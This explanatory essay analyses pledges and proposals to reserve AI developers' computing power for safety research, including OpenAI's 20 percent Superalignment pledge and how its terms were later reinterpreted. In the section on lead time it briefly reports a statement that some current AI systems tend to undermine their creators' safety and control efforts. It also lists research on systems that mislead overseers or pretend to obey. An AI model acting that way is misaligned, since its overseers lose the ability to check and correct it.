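# Constant and capability-indexed commitments of computing power to AI safety

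## How AI developers divide their computing power, and what a safety commitment promises

A safety compute commitment reserves part of an AI developer's computing power for work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. The developer can promise this voluntarily, or a government can require it. In 2023, leading scientists made a similar request, calling on developers to give at least one-third of their research and development (R&D) budgets to safety and ethical use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made its own pledge that year. Some later proposals raise the share as AI systems become more capable. Comparing these pledges and proposals requires knowing what total each percentage refers to.

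### Compute and its three uses

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* defines it as the specialised chips, data centres and power that developers need to train AI models and run them for customers. One way to measure compute is to count chips and weight them by how powerful they are, usually in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia processor. By that measure, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, probably had more than a million, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Compute can also be measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour, or in money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026,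 up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a developer's computing power into three uses. Serving customers, or inference, means running finished models for paying users. Capability research covers training more powerful models and running experiments to find better ways to build them. Safety research is work meant to lower the chance that any of these models does serious harm. All three use the same chips, so time a chip spends on one use is unavailable for the other two.

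The division of computing power varies a good deal in practice. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year before. OpenAI moved the other way, putting about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, according to estimates that Gan collects. Much less data is available on safety. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reported Anthropic's own figure that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July 2026.

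Real accounts also have entries that don't fit neatly into any of the three uses, such as free users, the company's own use of its models, and idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sketches what a public disclosure might look like. In its invented example, 19 percent of compute serves customers, 64 percent goes to capability R&D, 4 percent to other R&D, 4 percent to "safeguard classifiers" (models that screen traffic for misuse), and 7 percent sits idle. If all the other R&D is safety work, the developer could report either 4 or 8 percent for safety, depending on whether it counts the classifiers, which protect people but aren't research.

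### The safety share

The safety share is the compute used for safety divided by some total, called the base. Under the split that Gan assumes as a starting point, a developer with 100 units of compute uses 45 to serve customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety research. Safety then has 5 percent of all compute, but 9.1 percent of R&D compute, which is the 55 units used for capability and safety research together. Both figures are correct, but the share of R&D compute makes the same allocation look more generous.

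Suppose the developer agrees to give safety one-third of its R&D compute. If R&D compute stays at 55 units, safety gets 18.3 units and capability research drops from 50 units to 36.7. If the extra safety compute comes from customers instead, capability research keeps its 50 units and safety needs 25 to make up a third of the new R&D total of 75, which leaves 25 for customers. The same promise can therefore give safety 18.3 units or 25, and it can slow capability research or leave it unchanged.

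The table sets out these cases along with two rules that use all compute as the base.

| Rule | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Safety as share of all compute | Safety as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5% | 9.1% |
| One-third of R&D compute, taken from capability research | 45 | 36.7 | 18.3 | 18.3% | 33.3% |
| One-third of R&D compute, taken from customers | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25% | 33.3% |
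| One-quarter of all compute, taken from capability research | 45 | 30 | 25 | 25% | 45.5% |
| 70% customers, 25% safety, 5% capability research | 70 | 5 | 25 | 25% | 83.3% |

In the last three rows, safety gets the same 25 units, while capability research gets 50, then 30, then 5. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so progress would run at about 77 percent of the 50-unit pace with 30 units and about 32 percent with 5. The bottom rule is therefore mostly a rule for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable systems, and this isn't apparent from the 25 percent figure alone.

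Reporting can also obscure what a percentage is a share of. Soni gave Anthropic's 6 percent as a share of the compute used for AI research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported the same disclosure as 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" and said that this share went to safety monitoring. If research took two-thirds of Anthropic's compute that week, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of the company's total.

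### Money, chips, people and absolute amounts

The scientists' call in 2023 concerned budgets, which pay for salaries as well as chips, so a share of the budget can differ from a share of compute. Epoch AI points out that, even within spending on chips, a dollar of R&D compute may yield less calculation than a dollar spent on a final training run, because experiments tend to use the chips less fully. The hourly price of AI chips also rose by around 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so a safety budget fixed in dollars bought less computation in May than in January.

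The share of staff working on safety is an even worse guide to safety's share of compute. If the developer in the example employs 1,000 researchers and 200 of them work on safety, safety has 20 percent of the staff but 9.1 percent of R&D compute. Each capability researcher then has, on average, two and a half times as much compute as each safety researcher. Headcounts also become less informative as AI agents take over research work. In August 2026, Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time.

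A constant share of a growing stock of computing power is a growing amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. A constant 5 percent for safety would have come to 5,000, then 20,000, then 85,000, a seventeenfold increase with no change to the promise. Capability research at a constant share would have grown just as fast, so its tenfold lead in the example would have stayed tenfold while the gap in chips widened.

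A fixed amount, by contrast, becomes a smaller share of a developer's compute as its stock grows. A reserve of 20,000 H100-equivalents would have been 20 percent of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2023, 5 percent a year later and a little over 1 percent at the end of 2025. Whether a pledge is for a fixed amount or a fixed share depends on its wording. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, which is much closer to a fixed amount than "20 percent" suggests.

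This growth may not last. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. But its researchers expect that within a few years the largest developers may be using so much of the world's supply that their growth has to slow to the pace at which the industry can add capacity. A constant share would then no longer bring large automatic increases in safety compute, and any further increase would have to come out of one of the other two uses.

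### What a commitment has to fix

A percentage on its own leaves at least five things open.

1. The base. Beyond the choice between all compute and R&D compute, someone has to decide whose chips belong in the total. Cloud companies such as Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that capacity is the developer's, since the developer may have no power to move it to research. Epoch AI estimates that including Microsoft's share would have raised OpenAI's total by around 25 percent. A 5 percent safety share of the smaller total is 4 percent of the larger one.

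2. What counts as safety. Much research makes models both safer and more useful. Anthropic counted work that advanced the two equally as capability work, which made its 6 percent a conservative figure. The opposite convention would have produced a higher number from the same records, and disputes over that boundary are a subject in themselves.

3. The period. Anthropic's figure covers one week. Large training runs start and stop, so a different week could give a different answer. If the developer has to meet the share every week, it can't concentrate safety work in the months when it would help most. An annual average allows that, and it also allows the developer to put the work off until December.

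4. Who measures. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* the company reported on itself, though it also plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants regular company reports that third-party auditors verify. In the full version of the disclosure proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have each company log every workload in GPU-hours, with capability work and other work kept apart. Companies don't necessarily keep such books now. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that the 6 percent rests on best-effort labels.

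5. What follows a breach. The developer might have to publish the shortfall, make up the missing compute in the next quarter, pay a fine or halt a training run. If the commitment names no consequence, only the developer's reputation stands behind it.

In a White House accord signed in September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended), with internal controls and independent auditors. But as Gan observes, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and leaves open whether that compute should be taken from customers or from capability research.

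### Two families of rule

A constant share is a fraction of money or compute that the developer or regulator fixes in advance and keeps as AI systems become more capable. The call for one-third of R&D budgets is an example. The amount of safety work still changes with the size of the total. A constant share may be an exact allocation or a floor that the developer may exceed. Either way, applying the rule requires measuring where the money or compute went, but not how capable the systems are.

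A capability-indexed share changes by a stated rule as measured capability changes. The rule needs a measure of capability and at least one trigger, the level at which a new share applies. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer ptd proposes that developers give 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their systems reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a larger share after that. The index combines results from many tests of AI ability, and the post puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 169 points. The trigger can also be a judgement about risk. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose defining thresholds at which the automation of AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. A developer that crossed one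 would receive incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, and to put some of them into work that makes further automation safer. The proposal includes no percentage. The share can also go down, as in some of the rules Gan tests, which give safety a large share at the start and cut it once systems pass a set milestone.

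## The case for a constant share

The best-known proposal for a constant share is in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023 by 24 authors, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The paper called on major tech companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets "to ensuring safety and ethical use, comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". It warned that companies were racing to build systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and were spending far less on making them safe.

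### The texts and their wording

In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues published a revised version in *Science*. They addressed the same companies and funders and kept the same fraction, but tied the money more closely to a list of research problems. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

"Safety and ethical use" covers much more than alignment. The October list has five research areas:

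- overseeing systems that may mislead their overseers;
- making systems behave reliably in new situations;
- understanding their inner workings;
- testing them for dangerous abilities;
- preparing for failures that researchers had so far seen only in theory.

A later draft added a sixth area, "inclusive AI development", which covers reducing bias and representing the values of the many populations AI will affect. A company could count its fairness team, and perhaps its content filters, towards the promised third without doing any research on loss of control. The value of the promise depends heavily on what a company can count as safety work.

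The target is a share of the AI R&D budget, so a company could meet it with little extra computing power. For example, a company might spend 100 on AI R&D, with 60 going to chips and 40 to salaries, grants and everything else. If safety gets 25 of the 40 and 8 of the 60, it has 33 percent of the budget but only 13 percent of R&D compute.

The same figure soon appeared in a statement from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" of one-third of their AI R&D, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The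 developers' commitment is slightly narrower in the Chinese text, which specifies safety *research* rather than just "AI safety". Six of the 19 signatories had also written the October paper, so the statement is weak evidence of independent agreement on the number.

In March 2024 the second meeting, in Beijing, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which again called on developers and government funders to spend at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. The statement from the Venice meeting that September, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), omitted the one-third figure and called for new global funds for independent safety research to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI R&D spending. More recent texts also tend to leave the share unspecified. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's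 *Singapore Consensus* (2026) describes its purpose as driving investment in safety research so that it "keeps pace" with capabilities, which compares two growth rates without setting a share.

Some Chinese signatories asked for less when speaking individually. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, signed the Ditchley statement in October 2023. The news site Sixth Tone reported that in late November he called for 10 percent of capital, while the investor and AI entrepreneur Lee Kai-Fu proposed at least one-fifth of researchers. Zhang repeated the 10 percent figure the following March, according to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed both IDAIS statements and then suggested 10 or 15 percent of AI R&D. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a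 newsletter on Chinese AI policy, treated both Zhangs' figures as falling short of the one-third they had signed.

| Date | Source of the call | Who should pay | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bengio and colleagues | Major tech companies and public funders | At least one-third | AI R&D budget |
| October 2023 | Ditchley statement | Leading developers, with governments matching the proportion | At least one-third | AI R&D |
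| November 2023 | Lee Kai-Fu | AI companies | At least one-fifth | Researchers |
| November 2023 | Zhang Ya-Qin | AI companies | 10% | Capital |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement | Developers and government funders | At least one-third | AI R&D budget |
| March 2024 | Zhang Hongjiang | AI developers | At least 10 or 15% | AI R&D |
| May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, revised | Major tech companies and public funders | At least one-third | AI R&D budget |

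The numbers in the table aren't all on the same scale. If "capital" means everything a company spends, and R&D is 30 percent of that, then 10 percent of capital is one-third of R&D. If R&D is 60 percent of spending, the same 10 percent is one-sixth of R&D.

### Where one-third comes from

Neither version of the paper contains a derivation of the share. In the *Science* text, the sentence with the figure cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 survey of open research questions, which supports the claim that there is a lot to do. Deriving a share would require an estimate of what solving those problems costs, or of how much risk another dollar of safety work removes compared with one spent elsewhere, and nobody had a credible estimate of either in 2023.

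The phrase "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities" doesn't specify an exact share either. If all R&D other than safety is capability research, a one-third share for safety leaves capability research with twice as much. Equal funding would then take a half, which "at least one-third" allows but doesn't require. A one-third share makes the two equal only if another third of R&D goes to work that is neither. The phrase most naturally means that safety funding should be of the same order of magnitude as capability funding. In the example split from the previous section, a one-third share would reduce the ratio of capability compute to safety compute from ten to one to two to one.

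According to Concordia AI, Zhang Hongjiang argued that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 percent of their R&D on safety, so 10 or 15 percent was a modest request for a technology that might cause human extinction. The comparison is loose, because nearly all engineering in a mature industry that sells a dangerous product serves safety in some way. The 95 percent figure probably reflects how the industry classifies its spending as much as what it gives up for safety.

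The proposed shares range from 10 percent to one-third or more. Anthropic reported spending about 6 percent of its research compute on safety, and safety research made up perhaps 1 to 3 percent of publications. If the right share lies anywhere in the proposed range, spending on safety should rise. This is a fairly strong argument for a large increase but a weak one for one-third in particular.

### Lead time

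Bengio and colleagues mainly argued that time was short. In 2023 they wrote that if developers built advanced autonomous systems at that point, nobody would know how to make them safe or test them properly. They added that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI "decades could be too long". They also doubted that better models alone would solve the problem, because a more capable system is also better at producing false answers that convince the people checking it.

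Money spent later can't fully replace money spent early because some research has to happen in order. If a line of work needs eight experiments, each designed from the results of the one before and each taking three months, it takes two years however many chips the team has. Researchers also take years to train, and people are more likely to enter a field if they expect it to have funding when they finish.

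Critics of early spending reply that it may go on the wrong systems. Bengio and colleagues themselves expected future models to fail in ways that researchers had seen only in theory, such as pretending to obey, and it is hard to run experiments on a failure that no existing model shows. This objection is somewhat weaker now that researchers have real cases to study. At the 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, the IDAIS signatories stated that some current systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. But these cases also support the critics, because a team that waited until 2025 had better material than one that started in 2023. Formal models of early and late spending are meant to weigh these two effects against each other.

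Even if the lead-time argument succeeds, it supports a large share now but gives no reason to keep that share constant, so a constant share needs further support. A rule that started at one-third and rose to one-half would satisfy the argument equally well.

### Promising before the pressure peaks

One such reason is that a developer can settle on a constant share once, early, before it knows how far the promise will set it back. In the example split, taking safety's one-third of R&D compute from capability research would slow that research to about 86 percent of its former pace, on Gan's square-root assumption. After a year, the developer would be roughly seven weeks behind where it would have been. A company with a comfortable lead might accept that, but one whose nearest rival is two months behind would lose most of its lead.

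Bengio and colleagues wrote that without rules, companies may seek an edge by pushing capabilities forward while cutting corners on safety. A company that has already promised a share of its computing power to safety can give in to this pressure only by breaking a public commitment, rather than by quietly declining to make one. An early promise also keeps capability teams from coming to depend on the reserved chips.

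The pressure that makes an early promise useful also gives the company a reason to break it. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which by press accounts the company did not honour, is the obvious warning, and the Beijing statement is a milder one. Its signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Concordia AI pointed out that the statement has no binding requirements, so neither company had committed itself to any concrete measure. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of its own.

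Defenders can answer that this shows the need for a stronger promise, with an auditor and a penalty, and that these terms should also be agreed on before the pressure peaks. This seems right, but it concedes part of the argument. Promising early does little if the company can break the promise without penalty, so the promise's effect depends mostly on enforcement.

A promise made early can also lock in a mistake. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators with enough expertise to "avoid inflexible laws", and a law that fixed a number chosen in 2023 without a derivation would be fairly inflexible. Unlike a detailed technical rule, though, a budget share lets researchers change what they study as the systems change. Setting a date to review the number would also help, although each review would give a company under pressure a chance to argue for a lower share.

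### One number, and no capability test

A single fraction is easy to understand, and journalists, investors and job applicants can compare 6 percent at one company with 15 percent at another without reading either company's safety policy. But the comparison works only if both companies use the same base and count the same activities, and the proposals in the table already differ in whether they use R&D budgets, capital or headcount. A standard definition could fix that, but the fraction still wouldn't measure results. Two developers could each spend one-third on safety, one trying to understand how its models work and the other mostly running customer-facing filters.

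A constant share also works when capability tests fail. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2024 that current tests sometimes reveal dangerous abilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a model that lacked an ability in one test may show it in a slightly different setting. Developers have discovered some abilities only well after releasing a model. A commitment triggered by test results can therefore start late, while a constant share is already in effect. A constant share also provides computing power for better tests, since risk evaluation is one of the research areas that Bengio and colleagues list.

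The paper also calls for safety standards that depend on what models can do, governance measures that start when AI reaches capability milestones, and "if-then commitments", in which companies say in advance which safety measures they will take if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. It therefore doesn't support using a constant share in place of capability rules. The two are compatible if the share is used for safety research and the capability rules control what developers may build and release. I think this is the most charitable reading, and probably the intended one.

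Ignoring capability also has a drawback, since a constant rule requires the same fraction of compute from a developer whose models are years behind the frontier as from one whose agents can break into other companies' computers. Bengio and colleagues wanted to spare small, predictable models from heavy rules, so even a constant share needs some test of which developers it covers. That test could be total spending on compute, which is easier to measure than capability.

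### Whether the field could absorb the money

If shares of publications roughly track shares of money, raising safety's share from its current 1 to 3 percent to one-third would increase safety research 11- to 33-fold. Anthropic, starting from 6 percent of its research compute, would need to increase its safety work five- to sixfold. If only half of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, one-third of that half would be about $1.5 billion in six months.

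It isn't clear that enough people know how to spend a one-third share well. A company that has to hit the target by the next quarter may fund weak projects or relabel much of its existing work as safety research. Public funders have the opposite problem, because their budgets can be tiny. Concordia AI described a 2024 programme at China's National Natural Science Foundation that would fund 25 AI projects at 800,000 yuan each and six larger ones at 3 million. The total is about $5 million, and one-third of that is less than $2 million.

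A developer with too few safety researchers to use a constant share could phase it in over several years. Much safety work, such as running large batches of tests or training models with deliberate flaws to see whether researchers can find them, can use a lot of chips with few people. AI agents can now run many experiments too, but people still have to judge whether the results are right, and those with that skill are among the hardest to hire. In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues also suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to pay for a result once someone produces it. Both let a funder offer a large sum before finding researchers to do the work.

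All of this favours announcing a high share early and reaching it gradually. It tells against demanding one-third at once.

### The genome project's set-aside

The Human Genome Project tried something similar, at a much lower percentage. This international effort to sequence human DNA began in the United States in 1990, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. In 1988 James Watson, the first head of the NIH's genome office, announced that part of the budget would go to studying the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the research. He first proposed about 3 percent and later 5, and neither figure seems to have been based on an estimate of what the work would cost. In 1993 Congress required the NIH to spend at least 5 percent. Over the life of the project, the two agencies spent roughly 3 to 5 percent of their annual genome budgets on ELSI.

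The set-aside survived Watson's departure in 1992 and was still in place in 1998, when the private company Celera began racing the public project to finish the sequence. This is some evidence for making binding commitments early, especially once they become law. The evidence is limited, though, because giving up 5 percent is much easier for a programme than giving up a third.

The money also grew gradually. The NIH genome budget went from about $60 million in 1990 to about $270 million in 2000, so 5 percent of it grew from $3 million to a little over $13 million. This money built up a field of research on genetic privacy, consent and discrimination, and supported a task force on genetic testing that reported in 1997. ELSI research also informed the long debate that led to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic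 information against them.

Early critics complained that the programme could study problems but not act on them. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives called for an independent body to turn such research into policy. Others objected that the agencies running the genome project also chose which of its critics to fund, so funded researchers were unlikely to ask whether parts of the project should stop. This weakness is worse for a safety share inside an AI company, since the company can both pick the research and decide whether to publish it.

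A floor may become a ceiling, because once a company has met its minimum, the people asking for more lose their best argument. In the genome case, the 1993 law required "not less than" 5 percent, and the agencies spent about that or less, as one would expect if the minimum had become the target. It could also mean that ethicists and lawyers had little use for more. For AI, the danger depends on the level. A floor of 5 or 10 percent could become the normal amount while risks grew. A floor of one-third could also become a ceiling, but a developer now at 6 percent would have to raise its share more than fivefold to reach it.

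## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and what became of it

On 5 July 2023, three months before Bengio and colleagues asked for one-third, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. The work would be done by a new team called Superalignment, led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Within eleven months both men had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. People who knew the team's work told the press that it never got close to a fifth, while OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping its promise. The pledge is worded loosely enough that both statements could be true.

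### The wording

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% applies to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so chips it bought later don't raise the amount. The pledge has an end date of July 2027 but sets no amount for any year before then.

OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to a particular team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation and bias. On a natural reading, the pledge covered any group that tested new oversight methods, even one that didn't report to Sutskever and Leike, but not a group that screened ChatGPT's output for abuse.

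These details were easy to miss, partly because OpenAI introduced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview recorded around the launch, Leike kept the limit, referring to the compute "secured so far". He had been less careful in a Twitter post, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the base as the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years", which changes a promise about existing chips into one about chips the company hadn't bought yet.

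OpenAI had a fairly good reason not to spend the compute evenly over time. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up that research. Before that, the team had to work out how to train such a system on tasks that people can't easily judge, how to search it for bad behaviour, and whether its tests would catch a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Most of the compute would therefore be useful towards the end of the project. However, the announcement gave no schedule, so nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI was starting late or breaking its promise.

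### What the team received

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his departure. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Fortune). OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, into other research groups.

Four days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team all said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its chips came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered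 the refusals, and the sources said that other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, were involved in them. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

One source said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and the bulk of the compute in the fourth year.

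Five sources said that the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The pledge may therefore have worked somewhat better while Sutskever had power, or it may never have worked. On both accounts, the team needed a powerful executive to get chips that OpenAI had already promised publicly.

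The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have had grievances. But they agreed on the central point, and Leike, who had co-written the pledge, said under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". This is good evidence about the Superalignment team, though it doesn't show how much compute other teams used for superintelligence alignment.

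A more precise figure appeared in 2026. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation found that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. This second-hand account doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or to everything it had later. If the figure counts chips without adjusting for their power, the team's share of actual computing power was even lower. The figure fits what Fortune's sources said, but it is best treated as a reported estimate.

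The team may also have been too small to use the full 20 percent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and 20 percent of that would have been 800 for each of the 25 people left on the team in May 2024. Still, a lack of staff doesn't explain why managers turned down requests from a team that had received far less than promised. The sources said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

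### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In July 2024, five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). They left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date" and widened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety. They asked OpenAI to describe its steps if the answer was yes, and to give the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

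Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). His letter still applied the 20 percent only to resources that OpenAI "had secured", but he wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Altman omitted the limit to secured resources in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

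| Date | Who was speaking | 20 percent of what | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Over four years |
| July 2024 | Five senators | Its computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not specified |
| July 2024 | Kwon | Computing resources it had secured | Safety work across the company | Over multiple years |
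| August 2024 | Altman | The computing resources | Safety efforts across the company | Not specified |

OpenAI had a point about who would receive the computing power, since the 2023 announcement does anticipate work by many teams. But superintelligence alignment is a much narrower purpose than safety work across the company. In May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that they would put much more emphasis on testing models in development. Most of that testing would count under Altman's version of the pledge, but probably only a little would under the original. Any company that pledges a share of its computing power to safety could relabel other work as safety, but OpenAI changed the definition a year after making the promise.

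Fortune's sources described one team's chips, while Kwon described computing power across the whole company over several years. Checking Kwon's claim would require the size of the July 2023 stock and a record of which workloads had counted toward the pledge since then. OpenAI's announcement did not give the size of the stock, and Kwon did not tell the senators how much computing power safety work had received.

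### What 20 percent came to

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's compute doubles every year, growing smoothly from July 2023. A stock-year is the work that OpenAI's July 2023 stock of compute could do in one year. The total for the four years is the area under 2^t from t = 0 to t = 4, which is (16 − 1) / ln 2, or 21.6 stock-years. The fourth year accounts for 11.5 of these, more than half.

If OpenAI reserves 20 percent of the starting stock for the whole period, safety gets 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 stock-years, or 3.7 percent of the total. If it spreads 20 percent of one stock-year over the four years, safety gets 0.2 stock-years, or 0.9 percent. The table also includes a true constant share for comparison and a back-loaded version like the one Fortune's source described, with 1 percent of a stock-year in each of the first three years and 17 percent in the fourth.

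| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute, in stock-years | Share of first year's compute | Share of fourth year's compute | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the growing stock | 4.3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 stock, reserved throughout | 0.8 | 13.9% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 20% of one stock-year, 5% in each year | 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 20% of one stock-year, mostly in the fourth year | 0.2 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

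Safety gets more than 20 times as much under the most generous reading as under the least generous ones, and the pledge's wording rules out only the most generous. The results also depend on the growth rate. If the stock doubled in one jump at the end of each year, the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 stock-years, and the two shares in the middle of the range would rise from 3.7 and 0.9 percent to 5.3 and 1.3 percent. Actual growth has been faster than doubling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace for all four years, the two shares would be 0.4 and 0.1 percent.

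"Secured" might also have included compute that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, since companies sign contracts for chips well before they arrive. This reading is more favorable to OpenAI. Suppose its contracts in July 2023 already covered the first two years of doubling, after which the contracted supply would stay flat. The base would then be 12.3 stock-years, and 20 percent of it would be 11 percent of all the compute OpenAI used by July 2027. Outsiders can't test this without the contracts.

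Reserving a fifth of the starting stock would have taken about 14 percent of OpenAI's compute in the first year, and the even spread would have taken 3.5 percent. The team's reported share of 1 to 2 percent is below both and fits only the back-loaded reading, under which OpenAI could give the team very little for three years without breaking its pledge.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI could have met this version of the pledge with a small share of a year's computing power. If its July 2023 stock was 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is probably too high because that is Epoch AI's figure for the end of that year, then 20 percent of a stock-year is 20,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that much work in under five days, and even the 0.8 stock-years in about 17 days. OpenAI may already have passed the lower figure,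 especially if it counts the compute it shifted to safety in 2026, and it has until July 2027 in any case. It could meet the literal terms without having given the Superalignment team the support the announcement led people to expect.

### Which faults belong to constant shares

Freezing the base made the pledge a fixed amount rather than a constant share. This was probably at least partly deliberate, since a fixed amount is safer to promise for a company that expects to grow very quickly. Under the doubling assumption, a constant 20 percent share would have taken 2.3 stock-years in the fourth year alone, almost three times what reserving a fifth of the starting stock would take over all four years.

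The frozen base also makes the reported outcome harder to excuse. The pledged 20 percent of the July 2023 stock became a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute every month, whereas a company that had pledged a constant share of a growing stock could argue that it had become too expensive. If the stock doubled annually, the pledged amount would have been about 11 percent of it by the time Leike resigned. The team's sources described a failure to provide even that, so the episode is weak evidence that developers can't afford constant shares.

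The missing timetable is also a drafting fault. The default timetable for a constant share is the same fraction every quarter or year, so OpenAI would have had to state only the period. A capability-indexed promise that said "over the next four years" instead of giving a date or a trigger would have had the same problem.

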